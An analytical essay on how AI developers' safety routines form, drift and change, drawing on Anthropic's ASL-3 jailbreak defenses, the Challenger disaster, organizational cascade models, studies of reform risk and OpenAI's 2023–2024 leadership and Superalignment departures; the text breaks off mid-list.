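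Holden Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 to work on its scaling policy, has said that the researchers who developed the classifiers prioritized them largely because the policy created pressure to resist jailbreaks. He said much of the remaining work on the defenses was coordinating people with different managers, priorities and opinions about what was dangerous.

Developers become more reliable at each of the six tasks Karnofsky lists as they repeat it. They would have to relearn some of each task if they changed methods, for example by replacing text classifiers with detectors that monitor the model's internal activity.

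| Task | What a settled routine provides | What people would have to relearn |
|---|---|---|
| Building classifiers into the production systems | Filters run on the traffic they are meant to cover | How to connect the detectors and test them on real traffic |
| Keeping the systems smooth and cheap | Predictable costs and delays | How much protection a given amount of computing buys |
| Updating production systems as classifiers change | Updates that leave no gaps in protection | Which updates can break the detectors |
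| Handling complaints about false positives, harmless requests that the filter blocks | Staff recognize common errors and know the fixes | Which harmless requests the detectors block |
| Deciding which customers get exemptions | Similar customers get similar answers | Whether the old exemptions are still necessary or safe |
| Working with partners that offer the models on their own platforms | The same protection wherever customers use the model | How each partner can install and check the detectors |

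Some of the work would carry over to a new method. Staff in different departments would already know whom to call, and partners would already have agreed in principle to run the same protections as Anthropic. Karnofsky expects some of these abilities to be useful against other kinds of misuse. Experience with coordination would probably remain more useful after a change of method than experience with a particular classifier.

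Anthropic also gave people reasons to keep the routine going. Its Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive responsible for carrying out the policy, took part in decisions across the company that might weaken the defenses and met regularly with staff from many departments. The company published a report explaining why it believed it met the ASL-3 standard. When employees later discussed changing a classifier or granting an exemption, they often pointed out that they would have to explain the change in the next update. This discourages changes that increase risk more than changes that reduce it, because improvements are easier to explain.

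Karnofsky believes that Anthropic would not have become this resistant to jailbreaks without something very much like its policy. This is an insider's judgment, and it can't be checked against what would have happened without a policy. He is also unsure whether the result justified the effort and attention it received.

The security half of ASL-3 went less smoothly. Some employees thought the goal was to stop even sophisticated colleagues with authorized access from stealing the model weights, while others assumed a lower standard. Much of the effort went into a few measures, especially limits on how fast data could leave Anthropic's systems. Karnofsky considers those limits a reasonable bet but worries that the company neglected many smaller, duller security improvements. A routine makes an organization reliable at the tasks it covers, but it can also draw people away from equally important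 tasks that no routine covers.

### Standards that slip inside a stable routine

A routine can stay the same while the standard it enforces gets weaker. The best-known account of how this happens concerns the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart shortly after launch on January 28, 1986, killing all seven people on board. Rubber rings that sealed a joint in one of its booster rockets had failed on an unusually cold morning. The sociologist Diane Vaughan concluded in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) that managers had largely followed the rules, although many people assumed they had broken them to keep to a schedule.

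NASA's engineers had not expected hot gas to damage the rings, but it eroded one on the second shuttle flight, in November 1981. They calculated that the ring could lose more material and still seal, and there was a second ring behind it, so they judged the risk acceptable. Similar damage on later flights was within the limits they had already accepted, and when the damage was worse, they extended the analysis and accepted that too. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance. NASA's formal reviews continued throughout, and each successful flight seemed to confirm the previous decision.

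On the evening before the Challenger launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, argued against flying in the cold. They lacked the kind of data that NASA's reviews normally required, and their own managers overruled them. The routine of requiring such data had made NASA's decisions rigorous, but it also made it hard for the engineers to act on a well-founded worry that they could not quantify.

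Vaughan also described structural secrecy, meaning that the way an organization divides its work can keep people from knowing things that nobody is trying to hide. Specialists understood the rings, but managers higher up saw short summaries, and safety reviewers depended on the engineers for their information. AI developers may have a similar problem with work done by AI agents, because a manager who reads only a summary may miss the detail that matters.

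A developer's exemptions could drift in the way NASA's limits did. Reviewers might examine the first exemption from a biology filter for weeks, approve the second because it resembles the first, and approve the twentieth because it resembles the nineteenth, even though it has little in common with the first. Levitt and March mention one defense, declaring that an exception sets no precedent. An organization can then be flexible in one case and keep the rule for the next, but only if reviewers go back to the original standard each time.

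Long periods without an accident make such drift harder to notice. Levitt and March call it superstitious learning when people feel sure they have learned from experience but are wrong about which actions caused the results. If a catastrophe is unlikely in any given year, even a poor safety practice will usually be followed by a year without one. Levitt and March suggest that organizations can learn more from rare events by also studying accidents that could have happened, though accounts of such accidents depend on guesswork.

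### Habits built before they are needed

Raymond Arnold of Lightcone Infrastructure, a small software organization, argued in 2023 that developers of very powerful AI need careful habits well before they build it. Some developers hoped to use each generation of AI to help make the next one safe. Arnold pointed out that this works only if, at every step, somebody seriously asks whether the next model is safe to run and the company is ready to stop indefinitely if the answer is no.

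A company that had never paused would find it difficult to do so. Employees who did not believe in the danger might work around the rules. Managers might avoid discussing a pause because they had no other work for their staff, and researchers who disagreed could leave for a competitor. Arnold therefore advised small companies to stay small until they had a careful culture and a plan for keeping it as they grew. He thought large companies should start changing their culture at once and make this one of their top three priorities. He based the number on his own experience and admitted that he could not prove it.

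Arnold drew on research into high-reliability organizations, which do complicated and dangerous work but have very few serious accidents. The usual examples are aircraft carriers, air traffic control and nuclear power plants. He also cited a group of five Iowa hospitals where recorded serious safety events fell during about eight years of deliberate reform. This suggests that safety habits take a long time to build. However, as Arnold acknowledged, the group did not clearly define what it was counting. One group of hospitals also cannot show how long an AI developer would need.

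The research on aircraft carriers supports part of the argument. *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (1987), by Gene Rochlin, Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, describes flight decks where even the most junior sailor could stop operations on seeing a danger, and was expected to. Crews changed constantly, so training never ended. Rochlin and his coauthors thought this turnover caused problems but also helped spread new ideas and kept people looking for better ways to work. An AI developer that hires rapidly can therefore still be reliable, provided it puts as much effort into training as a navy does.

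The comparison is weaker in other ways. A carrier's crew launches and lands aircraft many times a day and soon finds out whether a procedure works. A developer decides whether to release a major model perhaps a few times a year, and a mistake may take months to show. Carrier technology also changes more slowly than AI models do. And researchers chose to study these organizations because they had few accidents, so their habits may be just as common in organizations that had many. The political scientist Scott Sagan looked for failures instead, and in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) he described a series of dangerous near-accidents in the American system for controlling nuclear weapons, which had seemed highly reliable. He showed that the organizations involved had often failed to learn from them.

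Companies that design computer chips or self-driving cars may be a closer parallel to AI developers, since they also build something new each time and one serious error can cost them a lot of money. They often have a separate team, sometimes larger than the design team, whose job is to find faults before release. This team gets practice every day, even if the company releases a product only once a year.

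Research on high-reliability organizations also warns against preparing too rigidly. People with a detailed plan tend to interpret what they see to fit the plan, and may miss dangers it doesn't cover. The habits most worth building early are probably general ones, such as reporting near misses, letting the person who knows most decide, and stopping work when something looks wrong. Employees can practice these on today's models, and the habits would still be useful if a new testing method made much of the team's technical skill obsolete.

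## How changing one rule forces other changes

Suppose the policy team at an AI developer decides that a new model must pass its biology tests before employees can use it, not just before customers can. The testing team now needs the model weeks earlier, so the training team has to hand over unfinished versions. The engineers who run the internal tools have to block access until the results arrive, and researchers who had counted on the model have to change their plans.

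A series of forced changes like this is called a cascade. In a 2003 paper, Hannan and colleagues modeled how long cascades last and why they are dangerous. Their model leaves out office politics, moral attachment to old arrangements and the effects of learning, all of which can also delay a change. In the model, a change can therefore be slow and harmful even if everyone in the organization wants it to succeed.

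### How a cascade spreads

In the model, an organization consists of units, such as teams or departments. One unit constrains another if its decisions create rules the other has to follow. A cascade starts when one unit changes a rule and another unit that complied with the old rule violates the new one. Hannan and colleagues assume that the affected unit takes the original change as given and adopts the first simple fix it finds, even if a different fix would have caused less trouble elsewhere. That fix may put further units in violation. The cascade ends when a fix puts no other unit in violation.

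By this definition, loosening a rule often starts no cascade, because units that met the stricter rule already comply with the weaker one. Long chains of dependence should therefore slow tightening much more than loosening. Loosening a rule can still force changes if other units rely on it. For example, if the security team uses monthly test results to decide who may access a model, it has to find another basis for that decision when the tests become less frequent.

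To calculate the size of a cascade, Hannan and colleagues record the dependencies in a matrix R, which has a row and a column for every unit. The entry in row i and column j is 1 if unit i constrains unit j, and 0 if it does not. They assume that a change in one unit puts each unit it directly constrains in violation with the same probability, τ. Each unit then has a centrality, which the following formula gives for all units at once:

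c = τR**1** + τ²R²**1** + τ³R³**1** + … = Σ τᵏRᵏ**1**, for k = 1, 2, 3, …

Here **1** is a column of ones. The matrix Rᵏ counts the routes of k steps from one unit to another, and a change travels the full length of each such route with probability τᵏ. Adding these probabilities over all routes that start at unit u gives c(u), the expected number of changes that a change in u forces. A unit at the end of two routes counts twice, since it may have to adjust twice.

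The other ingredient is viscosity, the typical time a unit takes to bring its work into line with a changed rule. The name comes from the difference between stirring honey and stirring water. If v is the viscosity, then:

expected total reorganizing time = v × c(u)

An organization's intricacy is the average centrality of its units. It is the expected number of forced changes when the first change is equally likely to start in any unit. The table compares three ways of connecting units A, B and C.

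| Pattern | Centrality of A | Centrality of A if τ = 0.5 | Intricacy if τ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A constrains B and C | 2τ | 1 | 0.33 |
| A constrains B, and B constrains C | τ + τ² | 0.75 | 0.42 |
| A constrains B and C, and B constrains C | 2τ + τ² | 1.25 | 0.58 |

Hannan and colleagues write that the top unit is more central in the chain than in the flat arrangement. Their formula shows that it is more central in the flat arrangement, although the chain does have higher intricacy.

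Total reorganizing time differs from calendar time because units can work in parallel. Suppose B and C both have to adjust and each needs two weeks. Together they spend four unit-weeks in both of the first two patterns. In the flat arrangement, both can finish after two weeks, but in the chain, C has to wait for B, so the cascade lasts four weeks. In the third pattern, C may be halfway through adjusting to A when B's change creates more work for it.

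A cascade can grow much larger when dependencies form loops. Suppose a policy team, a testing team and a product team each constrain the other two. If τ is 0.4, a change by any of them forces 4 more on average. If τ is 0.45, it forces 9, so slightly tighter dependence can cause far more disruption. At 0.5 the total number of changes has no limit, because each round causes another just as large, though in a real company somebody would eventually impose a compromise.

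### Core features as a matter of degree

Hannan and colleagues could in principle use centrality to measure how core a feature is, instead of relying on the fixed list from the 1984 paper. They considered one of that paper's examples a better guide than its list. A university often changes its textbooks, but replacing a liberal arts curriculum with vocational training would be extremely hard, because the curriculum determines how the university divides its resources.

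The new criterion also covers changes that Hannan and Freeman's old theory treated as fairly easy, such as changes to the organization chart. When General Motors gave its divisions more independence in 1920, it also had to change its product policy, its financial policy and the ways it coordinated the divisions. Alfred Sloan, who later ran the company, recalled that nobody could have worked out the details from the original plan.

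### A small and a large developer

The numbers in this example are invented. A small developer's policy team constrains two units, which constrain no other units. A large developer's policy team constrains four units, each of which constrains three more. τ is 0.5 in both companies. A unit takes two weeks to comply in the small company and four in the large one, perhaps because more people have to approve each adjustment.

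In the small company, c = 2 × 0.5 = 1, so a change by the policy team takes 1 × 2 = 2 unit-weeks. In the large one, c = 4 × 0.5 + 12 × 0.5² = 5, so the same change takes 5 × 4 = 20 unit-weeks. If the large company reorganized so that the twelve outer units no longer depended on the four in between, c would fall to 2 and the total to 8 unit-weeks.

| | Small developer | Large developer | Large developer without the second layer of dependence |
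|---|---|---|---|
| Units, including the policy team | 3 | 17 | 17 |
| Expected forced changes | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| Weeks per forced change | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Total reorganizing time in unit-weeks | 2 | 20 | 8 |
| Expected calendar time in weeks | 1.5 | 7.3 | 3.8 |
| Unit-weeks per unit in the company | 0.67 | 1.18 | 0.47 |

The calendar times assume that every adjustment takes exactly the typical time and that units start as soon as a change reaches them.

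The large company's change takes ten times as many unit-weeks as the small company's, because its additional dependencies require five times as many adjustments and each adjustment takes twice as long. Halving the time per adjustment would save the large company 10 unit-weeks, slightly less than the 12 it would save by removing the second layer. AI agents could shorten some adjustments, but not the time a unit spends waiting for people to check and approve the work.

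### From reorganizing to failure

Reorganizing is dangerous in the model because it distracts people from their usual work. Opportunities reach an organization at a steady rate, Λ, and spread evenly over its U units. A unit always misses some of them, and while it is reorganizing, it misses an additional share, d. The expected number of extra opportunities missed during a cascade is then:

d × (Λ / U) × v × c(u)

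An organization that misses more opportunities gains fewer resources, which makes it more likely to fail when something goes wrong. Hannan and colleagues conclude that the danger of a change increases with viscosity multiplied by intricacy. In 1984, Hannan and Freeman had assumed that the risk of failure rises during a reorganization, whereas Hannan and colleagues derive this from the other assumptions in their new model.

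Dividing by U matters when companies differ in size. In the example, the large developer spends ten times as many unit-weeks as the small one, but only 1.8 times as many per unit. If both had the same flow of opportunities, the large developer would miss 1.8 times as many extra ones. Hannan and colleagues leave out this division when they compare two organizations, so their conclusion holds only for organizations with the same number of units. The model is therefore weaker support than it first seems for the claim that reform is more dangerous to large organizations.

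The harm also depends on what competitors are doing. Sloan thought General Motors had survived its mistakes partly because its rivals, including Ford, were making serious ones too. Likewise, reorganizing may harm an AI developer less if its competitors are reorganizing at the same time.

### Forgotten rules and if-then commitments

Many rules have the form "if A happens, do B." As long as A never happens, an organization complies without doing anything. Hannan and colleagues point out that people tend to forget a rule that has been inactive for a long time. If a later change makes A true, the forgotten rule applies and may cause a conflict nobody planned for. For example, a developer might have signed a contract years ago that requires 90 days' notice before it withdraws a model from a hospital. The contract causes no trouble until the safety team orders the model withdrawn within a day.

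If-then safety commitments have the same logical form. A developer that has promised to stop training a model at a certain level of capability keeps the promise automatically until a model reaches that level. These commitments are harder to forget than an old contract because they are public and regular tests remind staff of the "if". Staff get less practice carrying out the "then", and they can remember a commitment without agreeing on what it requires.

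Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard may be an example. Employees disagreed about its scope, and the company narrowed it in the same month that it took effect. The timing fits the model, since a disagreement about a rule has no consequences while the rule is inactive but has to be settled once the rule applies. Developers could look for such conflicts earlier by rehearsing an event such as the withdrawal of an AI model, with each unit checking which of its contracts and procedures would come into force.

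### Connections that managers cannot see

People who start a change can underestimate how many other changes it will force, even if nobody has forgotten a rule, because they may not know how other units depend on one another. Hannan, Pólos and Carroll extended the model to include this limited foresight. They calculate a unit's centrality twice, once from all the connections and once from only those the unit can see. The difference, which they call opacity, is the expected number of forced changes that the unit does not foresee.

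Suppose the large developer's policy team in the invented example knows about the four units it constrains but not about the twelve beyond them. It expects 2 forced changes and 8 unit-weeks of work, when the true expected number of changes is 5. The unforeseen changes should also take longer, because nobody has planned for them and units cannot start on them in parallel. If each takes six weeks instead of four, the total is 2 × 4 + 3 × 6 = 26 unit-weeks, more than three times the estimate. Sensible managers may therefore begin reorganizations they would have avoided had they known how much work was involved. Delays grow further if many of the arrangements allowed by the official rules are unacceptable in the organization's culture.

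The three sociologists apply this to Barings, a British bank that collapsed in February 1995 after a trader in Singapore, Nick Leeson, ran up huge hidden losses. Barings was merging its largely independent securities business with the rest of the bank. During the merger, it was unclear who supervised Leeson, and the new controls were not working in time to catch the losses. The case illustrates how a reorganization can weaken supervision before improving it. But Leeson was also in charge of settling his own trades, which is a serious flaw in any bank, reorganizing or not.

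### Evidence from engineering

Changing one part of a product often means changing others, and engineers have studied these cascades in real projects. Pasqual and de Weck (2011), in *Multilayer Network Model for Analysis and Management of Change Propagation*, analyzed eight years of records from a program that developed a large sensor system, most of it software. The records covered 41,551 change requests and 501 engineers and administrators.

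Of these requests, 36,184 were not prompted by an earlier change. About 91 percent of those led to no further changes, and none set off a chain of more than five generations. Earlier requests prompted the other 5,367, or about 0.15 for each independent request. The average change in this program spread far less than the policy change in the invented example. But 80 percent of the changes were minor, so the average may be a poor guide to how far a new rule would spread when a policy team imposes it on several departments. Pasqual and de Weck also cite a study of Westland Helicopters in which changes rarely occurred alone, though they usually stopped within four generations.

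An earlier analysis of the sensor program, *Change propagation analysis in complex technical systems* (2009), found that engineers had carried out only 48.2 percent of the proposed changes. Change activity peaked late in the program, when engineers assembled and tested the parts and found work they had to redo. If the same is true of safety rules, some of the conflicts they cause will appear shortly before a model's release, when there is least time to resolve them.

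### Where the model's assumptions fail

Hannan and colleagues assume that τ is the same for every pair of units, one of several assumptions they call temporary simplifications. In the sensor program, though, some areas mostly absorbed changes and others multiplied them. Pasqual and de Weck found a similar difference between people. 74 percent of the coders received more changes from others than they passed on, while 53 percent of the testers and integrators passed on more than they received.

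Such differences can matter a lot. In the example of the large developer, suppose τ is 0.8 for the policy team's four links and 0.4 for the twelve links beyond them. The average over all sixteen links is still 0.5, but c rises from 5 to about 7. If the values are 0.2 and 0.6, the average is again 0.5, but c is only about 2.2. A company that knew its average τ exactly could still be wrong about the size of a cascade by a factor of three.

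The model also assumes that changes spread only along known dependencies. Of the forced changes that engineers accepted in the sensor program, 22 percent affected an area with no direct connection to the one where the change began. A lead engineer explained that people under deadline pressure had bypassed the system's intended structure to get a quick solution. AI developers often work under similar pressure, so their organization charts may leave out some of the connections through which changes spread.

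The calculation also assumes, for simplicity, that no unit has any slack. A testing team with spare staff can take on an extra test without delaying anyone else. *Change Propagation Analysis Considering Design Margins* (Brahma, Wynn and Isaksson, 2026) adds slack to an engineering model in which every pair of parts already has its own probability of passing on a change. It gives each part a margin, m, the largest change the part can absorb. A part passes on a change of size s only when s exceeds m, which happens with probability g = P(s > m). If each of the four intermediate units at the large developer could absorb half the changes that reached it, the second term of c would fall from 3 to 1.5, and the total work from 20 unit-weeks to 14.

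Brahma and colleagues demonstrate their method on a hairdryer with six parts, using partly invented numbers. The power supply was the most likely source of future changes, but adding margin to the fan reduced the spread of changes most for its cost. The example suggests that a developer's spare staff may do more good in a unit that has little slack and lies on many of the routes by which changes spread than in the most central unit.

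Finally, the model holds τ and v constant over time, so it leaves out learning. Practice should make adjustments faster. If each revision of a rule cut the time a unit needs by a tenth, four weeks would shrink to about 2.4 weeks after five revisions. Repeated changes can also slow adjustment by using up slack, a possibility that Long and Ferguson modeled in 2020, according to Brahma and colleagues. A company might then absorb several new safety rules easily and struggle with the next, even if it is no more demanding.

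### Modular design

Removing the second layer of dependence, as in the worked example, is a form of modular design. Units in a modular organization depend on one another only through a few agreed connections, so each can otherwise change freely. Brahma and colleagues cite research suggesting that modular products with well-defined connections can keep changes within one part.

An AI developer could apply this by standardizing what one team hands to the next. For example, the testing team might report each result to the release team as "pass" or "fail". The testers could then replace the test without affecting the release team. But adding a third result, such as "pass with restrictions", would change the agreed format, and every team that used it would have to adjust.

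Some safety measures cannot be confined to one unit. A developer that withdraws a model has to reach every product and partner that uses it. Independence can also make a unit harder to supervise. Barings' securities business grew quickly in its early years partly because the rest of the bank left it alone, but senior managers in London then knew too little about its work to control it. A developer made up of independent units would still need people who understand how the units' work fits together and are responsible for risks that no single unit covers.

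### Data for estimating the model

To estimate the model for a real developer, researchers would need the kind of records that Pasqual and de Weck had:

- which units set rules for which others, including informal connections;
- every change to a rule, with its date and the unit that made it;
- the changes each one forced, and the cases where a unit absorbed it;
- the dates when each affected unit fell out of compliance and when it complied again;
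- what the people who started the change expected it to affect;
- the work that each unit postponed or dropped in the meantime.

Researchers could estimate τ by dividing the number of forced changes by the number of times a change could have forced one. If units made 40 changes that could each have forced three others, and 30 of those 120 were forced, τ would be 0.25. Viscosity would be the average time units take to comply. Researchers would have to include units that had not yet complied, because leaving them out would make the company look faster than it is. They could estimate opacity by comparing the expected effects of changes with the actual ones.

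A developer may already have much of this information in the systems it uses to track tasks and code changes, but it would still have to link each forced change to its cause. Outsiders cannot reconstruct this information from the published versions of a safety framework.

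## What reform costs: failure and departures

If a cascade of forced changes distracts people from their work, organizations that change their core features should fail more often than similar ones that don't. Kelly and Amburgey found no such difference among airlines, but they had few changes to study. Other researchers have looked for the effect in larger populations, and one group looked in young technology companies, which are more like AI developers than airlines are.

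### How a good reform can endanger an organization

In a 1995 review of research on organizational change, William Barnett and Glenn Carroll distinguished between two effects of a change. The content effect comes from the difference between the old and new arrangements. The process effect, or reform risk, comes from the act of changing, whatever the new arrangement is.

If an AI developer gives its safety team the authority to block a release, the content effect might be fewer dangerous releases and more trust from customers. The process effect might include months of argument about who decides what, the resignation of a manager who has lost influence, and mistakes by people still following the old rules.

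A reform that helps an organization in the long run can still lower its chances of survival for years. In an invented example, 1,000 firms each have a 5 percent chance of failing in any year. Another 1,000 adopt a reform that eventually cuts that chance to 3 percent, but the change itself adds 6 percentage points of risk in the first year, and this added risk halves each year.

| Years after the reform | Chance of failure that year, with the reform | Surviving firms with the reform | Surviving firms without it |
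|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.0% | 910 | 950 |
| 2 | 6.0% | 855 | 903 |
| 3 | 4.5% | 817 | 857 |
| 4 | 3.8% | 786 | 815 |
| 6 | 3.2% | 736 | 735 |
| 10 | 3.0% | 650 | 599 |

The reformed firms take six years to catch up. If the new arrangement is likely to become obsolete before then, a manager who cares only about survival has a reason to keep the worse one.

The two effects are rarely this easy to separate in real data. Firms in trouble may be more likely to attempt a reform, and some of them would have failed anyway. Timing is one clue, because a process effect should fade as people get used to the new arrangement, while a content effect should last as long as the arrangement does.

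### Newspapers, car makers and charities

In *Resetting the Clock* (1993), Terry Amburgey, Dawn Kelly and William Barnett studied 193 years of data on 1,011 Finnish newspapers. When a newspaper made a major change, such as publishing more or less often, its risk of failure rose immediately and then declined. The size of this effect depended on the newspaper's age.

The title refers to the sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe's 1965 argument that new organizations fail more often than old ones, partly because their members are still learning their roles and partly because customers already have suppliers they know. Singh and Lumsden found that most studies supported him. A major change gives an established organization some of the same problems, because it makes people learn new roles and can unsettle customers.

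A newspaper that had made one change was also more likely to make another of the same kind, though this effect faded with time. It could therefore begin a second change before the danger from the first had passed.

In *Shifting Gears, Shifting Niches*, Dobrev, Kim and Carroll (2003) studied American car makers from 1885 to 1981. They found records of 2,197 companies, most small and short-lived, and counted 2,051 failures. A company failed if it closed, moved to another industry or disappeared from the records. They measured market position by the range of engine power across a company's models, and counted a change whenever the midpoint of that range moved from one year to the next.

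On average, changing position had no significant effect on failure. The effect depended on how many cars a company made in a year (S) and how wide its range of engines was in horsepower (W). With their rounded estimates, a change multiplied the hazard of failure by about:

exp(−0.33 + 0.22 ln S − 0.014 (ln S)² − 0.008W)

For a company with a very narrow range of engines, this comes to 0.7 at one car a year and 1.4 at 50 cars. It peaks at 1.7 at 2,600 cars, then falls to 1.4 at 100,000 and roughly 1 at a million. A wide range offset the danger, and at 2,600 cars a year a range of 67 horsepower was enough to cancel it, perhaps because such companies had practice in moving people and equipment between products.

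Dobrev and colleagues attribute the curve's rise to the complexity of larger companies, and its fall to the resources of the very largest, which could absorb a disruption and even shape their market. Google and Microsoft seem closer to the million-car end, where changing position added little or no danger. It is less clear where OpenAI and Anthropic belong.

Two features of the car study weaken it as evidence of reform risk. Companies moved their midpoint in about half of the years observed, which is very often for something meant to represent a core feature. The danger also showed no sign of fading with time after a change. The study cites two others with the same result, one on social movement organizations and one on car makers. In those cases, the companies may have suffered because they moved to a worse position, which would be a content effect.

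Some changes appear to do no harm. Jitendra Singh, Robert House and David Tucker (1986) tested several kinds of change in Toronto's voluntary social service organizations. Some were associated with a higher death rate among the organizations, others made no clear difference, and replacing the chief executive was associated with a lower death rate. They concluded that changes to the core tend to be dangerous, while changes at the periphery can help an organization adapt. But in a later study, Dobrev classed a comparable change, replacing a newspaper's editor-in-chief, as core.

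Matthew Kraatz and Edward Zajac's 1996 study of private American liberal arts colleges is harder to reconcile with the theory. They reported that many of the colleges had moved toward vocational training and had not suffered for it. Hannan and Freeman had used this same shift as an example of a core change. Students wanted the vocational courses, so the benefit of the new curriculum may have outweighed the disruption.

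Most researchers who have tested the prediction, in industries from wineries to radio stations, think their results support it. The evidence makes it likely that core changes are often dangerous for a time, but how dangerous depends heavily on what changes and who is changing it.

### What founders leave behind

Stinchcombe also argued that organizations retain features of the period in which they began, a pattern sociologists call imprinting. Founders build with the ideas, technology and kinds of employees available at the time. Their choices become established practice and persist after the original conditions are gone.

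Car makers that entered the industry in crowded years still had a higher risk of failure long afterwards. Singh and Lumsden give Carroll and Hannan's explanation that organizations that start amid intense competition have few resources to spare for building good routines, and that many settle in poor parts of the market and become committed to staying there.

OpenAI may be an example of imprinting. It began as a nonprofit research laboratory. In 2019 it created a company that could take investors' money, but left the nonprofit's board in control. By 2023 the company had a product with more than 100 million users, but it was still controlled by a board designed for a charity.

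### The Stanford project

The Stanford Project on Emerging Companies tested whether changing what founders had set up was dangerous for a company. Its researchers studied Silicon Valley technology companies that were mostly no more than ten years old and had at least ten employees. They first visited most of the companies in 1994 and 1995, when the typical one was six years old.

In *Labor Pains*, Baron, Hannan and Burton (2001) describe asking a founder of each company whether they had an organizational model in mind when they started it, and asking the current chief executive about the present model. The answers varied in what would keep employees at the company, how it would choose them, and how it would coordinate their work. Of 36 possible combinations, five were common and coherent enough to count as models.

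The counts in the table come from Hannan, Baron and colleagues (2006), in *Organizational identities and the hazard of change*, and cover 156 companies.

| Model | What keeps employees | How the company chooses them | How it coordinates work | Founders with this model | Companies that still had it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | Interesting work | Skills for the task | Colleagues and culture | 49 | 25 |
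| Star | Interesting work | Long-term potential | Professional standards | 13 | 6 |
| Commitment | A sense of belonging | Cultural fit | Colleagues and culture | 11 | 7 |
| Bureaucracy | Interesting work | Skills for the task | Formal procedures | 8 | 5 |
| Autocracy | Pay | Skills for the task | The boss's oversight | 5 | 3 |
| Other combinations | Varied | Varied | Varied | 70 | 48 |

By the time of the interviews, 75 of the 156 companies had changed their founders' model in some respect, including those that moved from one of the "other" combinations to another. The most common move between two of the five models was from engineering to bureaucracy, which 12 companies made. No company with a commitment founder became a bureaucracy.

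### Who leaves when the model changes

Baron and colleagues had usable figures on staff turnover for 101 companies between 1991 and 1995. The average company lost 13 percent of its employees a year. In their simplest analysis, if n is the number of respects (0 to 3) in which the current model differed from the founder's:

√(annual turnover in percent) = 2.594 + 0.660n

The equation predicts turnover of about 7 percent a year for a company that had kept its model, 11 percent after one change, 15 percent after two and 21 percent after three. (The paper gives the difference between no changes and three as 3.92 percentage points, but that is the square of the difference between the two rates' square roots. The equation implies about 14 points.) The relationship remained strong after controlling for age, size, industry and changes of chief executive.

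With 13 percent annual turnover, 57 percent of the original staff would remain after four years, compared with fewer than 30 percent if turnover were 26 percent.

The departures seem to have been concentrated among long-serving employees. Companies that had changed their model had fewer people with at least five years' service and more with six months or less, even compared with companies that had similar turnover. Baron and colleagues did not observe who left, so they infer this pattern from who remained. The pattern fits the idea that people resist losing arrangements they joined for and have mastered.

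Turnover was especially high at companies that moved to bureaucracy or autocracy, probably because Silicon Valley's engineers disliked working under either. Giving up the commitment or star model also seemed to hurt companies. However, some of these comparisons depend on one or two companies, and one of the largest effects comes from the only company that went from star to bureaucracy.

Replacing the chief executive made little difference to turnover once the analysis accounted for changes to the employment model. Turnover after a change of model may even have been slightly higher when the first chief executive was still in charge. Baron and colleagues suggest that employees had made their informal bargain with that person, whose continued presence reminded them that the company had broken it.

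Among 54 companies with the necessary data, those with higher turnover later had slower revenue growth. But after controlling for turnover, companies that had changed their model grew no more slowly than the others, and possibly faster. A change might therefore lead experienced people to leave and still benefit the company.

The researchers who studied turnover did not know when each company had changed its model, so they acknowledge that high turnover may have prompted some of the changes. They consider this unlikely, because a company that was losing staff would hardly respond by becoming an autocracy.

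### Which companies failed

The 2006 study addresses the timing problem by following the companies after the interviews, until June 2001. Of 154 companies, 28 failed, meaning they disbanded, vanished, or were sold in circumstances the press described as a failure.

Changing the founder's model roughly tripled the hazard of failure. Bringing in a chief executive from outside, without changing the model, had no detectable effect. Hannan and colleagues conclude that employees can accept a new leader more easily than a change in the kind of company they work for. They looked for changes whose benefits reliably outweighed the disruption and found none, but there were so few failures that they could easily have missed some.

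The tripling is also imprecise. By the usual statistical standard, the data are compatible with anything from a rise of about 16 percent to a ninefold increase. A hidden problem, such as a product that was not selling, could have led a company both to change its model and later to fail. Changing the model did not significantly affect a company's chance of going public, which was the main aim of many of these businesses.

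These companies resemble AI developers more closely than any other population researchers have studied. They were young, depended on scarce technical staff and competed in fast-moving markets. But they were much smaller, with a median of about 40 employees. The employment models also describe how a company treats its staff, while a safety commitment describes how it treats its products. The two overlap for people who join a developer because of its position on safety. Weakening the commitment may break their bargain with the company, much as changing the employment model would.

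### The removal and return of Sam Altman

On Friday, November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive and a co-founder, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. By Monday, more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, unless the directors resigned and brought Altman back. On Tuesday night, OpenAI announced that Altman would return, with a mostly new board.

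The threat may have been a reaction to an expected change. It cannot have been a reaction to a cascade of disruptions, because it came before anyone had changed how OpenAI worked. Haveman and Khaire (2004) observe that founders are more closely tied to an organization's identity than later managers are, and that strategy often changes after founders leave. The board had also chosen an outsider, Emmett Shear, as interim chief executive. Employees may have concluded that OpenAI was about to become slower and more cautious than the company they had joined.

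There are simpler explanations. Employees were waiting for a share sale that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the crisis put that sale at risk. Microsoft had offered them all jobs, which made their threat to leave low-risk and credible. The board explained little, Altman was popular, and few people would have wanted to be among the last holdouts. Because over nine in ten signed, comparing signers with non-signers would reveal little about which of these reasons mattered most.

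It is also unclear whether the dismissal was an attempt at safety reform. Many outsiders assumed so at the time. OpenAI said in March 2024 that a review by the law firm WilmerHale had traced the decision to a loss of trust between the board and Altman, and had ruled out product safety concerns as the cause. Either way, the board had the legal authority to choose the chief executive but could not use it against the will of nearly the whole staff.

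### The end of the Superalignment team

In July 2023, OpenAI created a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI gave the team four years and promised it 20 percent of the computing power the company had secured by then. Ilya Sutskever, a founder and OpenAI's chief scientist, led the team with Jan Leike.

On May 14, 2024, both announced that they were leaving. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that the team had struggled to get computing power. *Fortune* reported, citing several unnamed people, that OpenAI had never provided the promised 20 percent. Within days, OpenAI disbanded the team and moved its work into other research groups.

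Others who worked on the long-term dangers of AI also left. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had quit that spring, told *Fortune* in August that the number of people doing this work had fallen from about 30 to about 16. A group of 30 would lose about four people in a year at the average turnover of the Stanford companies. The gap is large, although Kokotajlo's count is one former employee's estimate and AI researchers had unusually good offers elsewhere.

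The pattern resembles the Stanford finding about long-serving employees. OpenAI had changed from a research laboratory into a company with a popular product, and some of the people who had joined the laboratory left. But there are other ways to explain it:

- Sutskever had voted to dismiss Altman in November before changing sides, which may have made it hard to stay whatever happened to the team.
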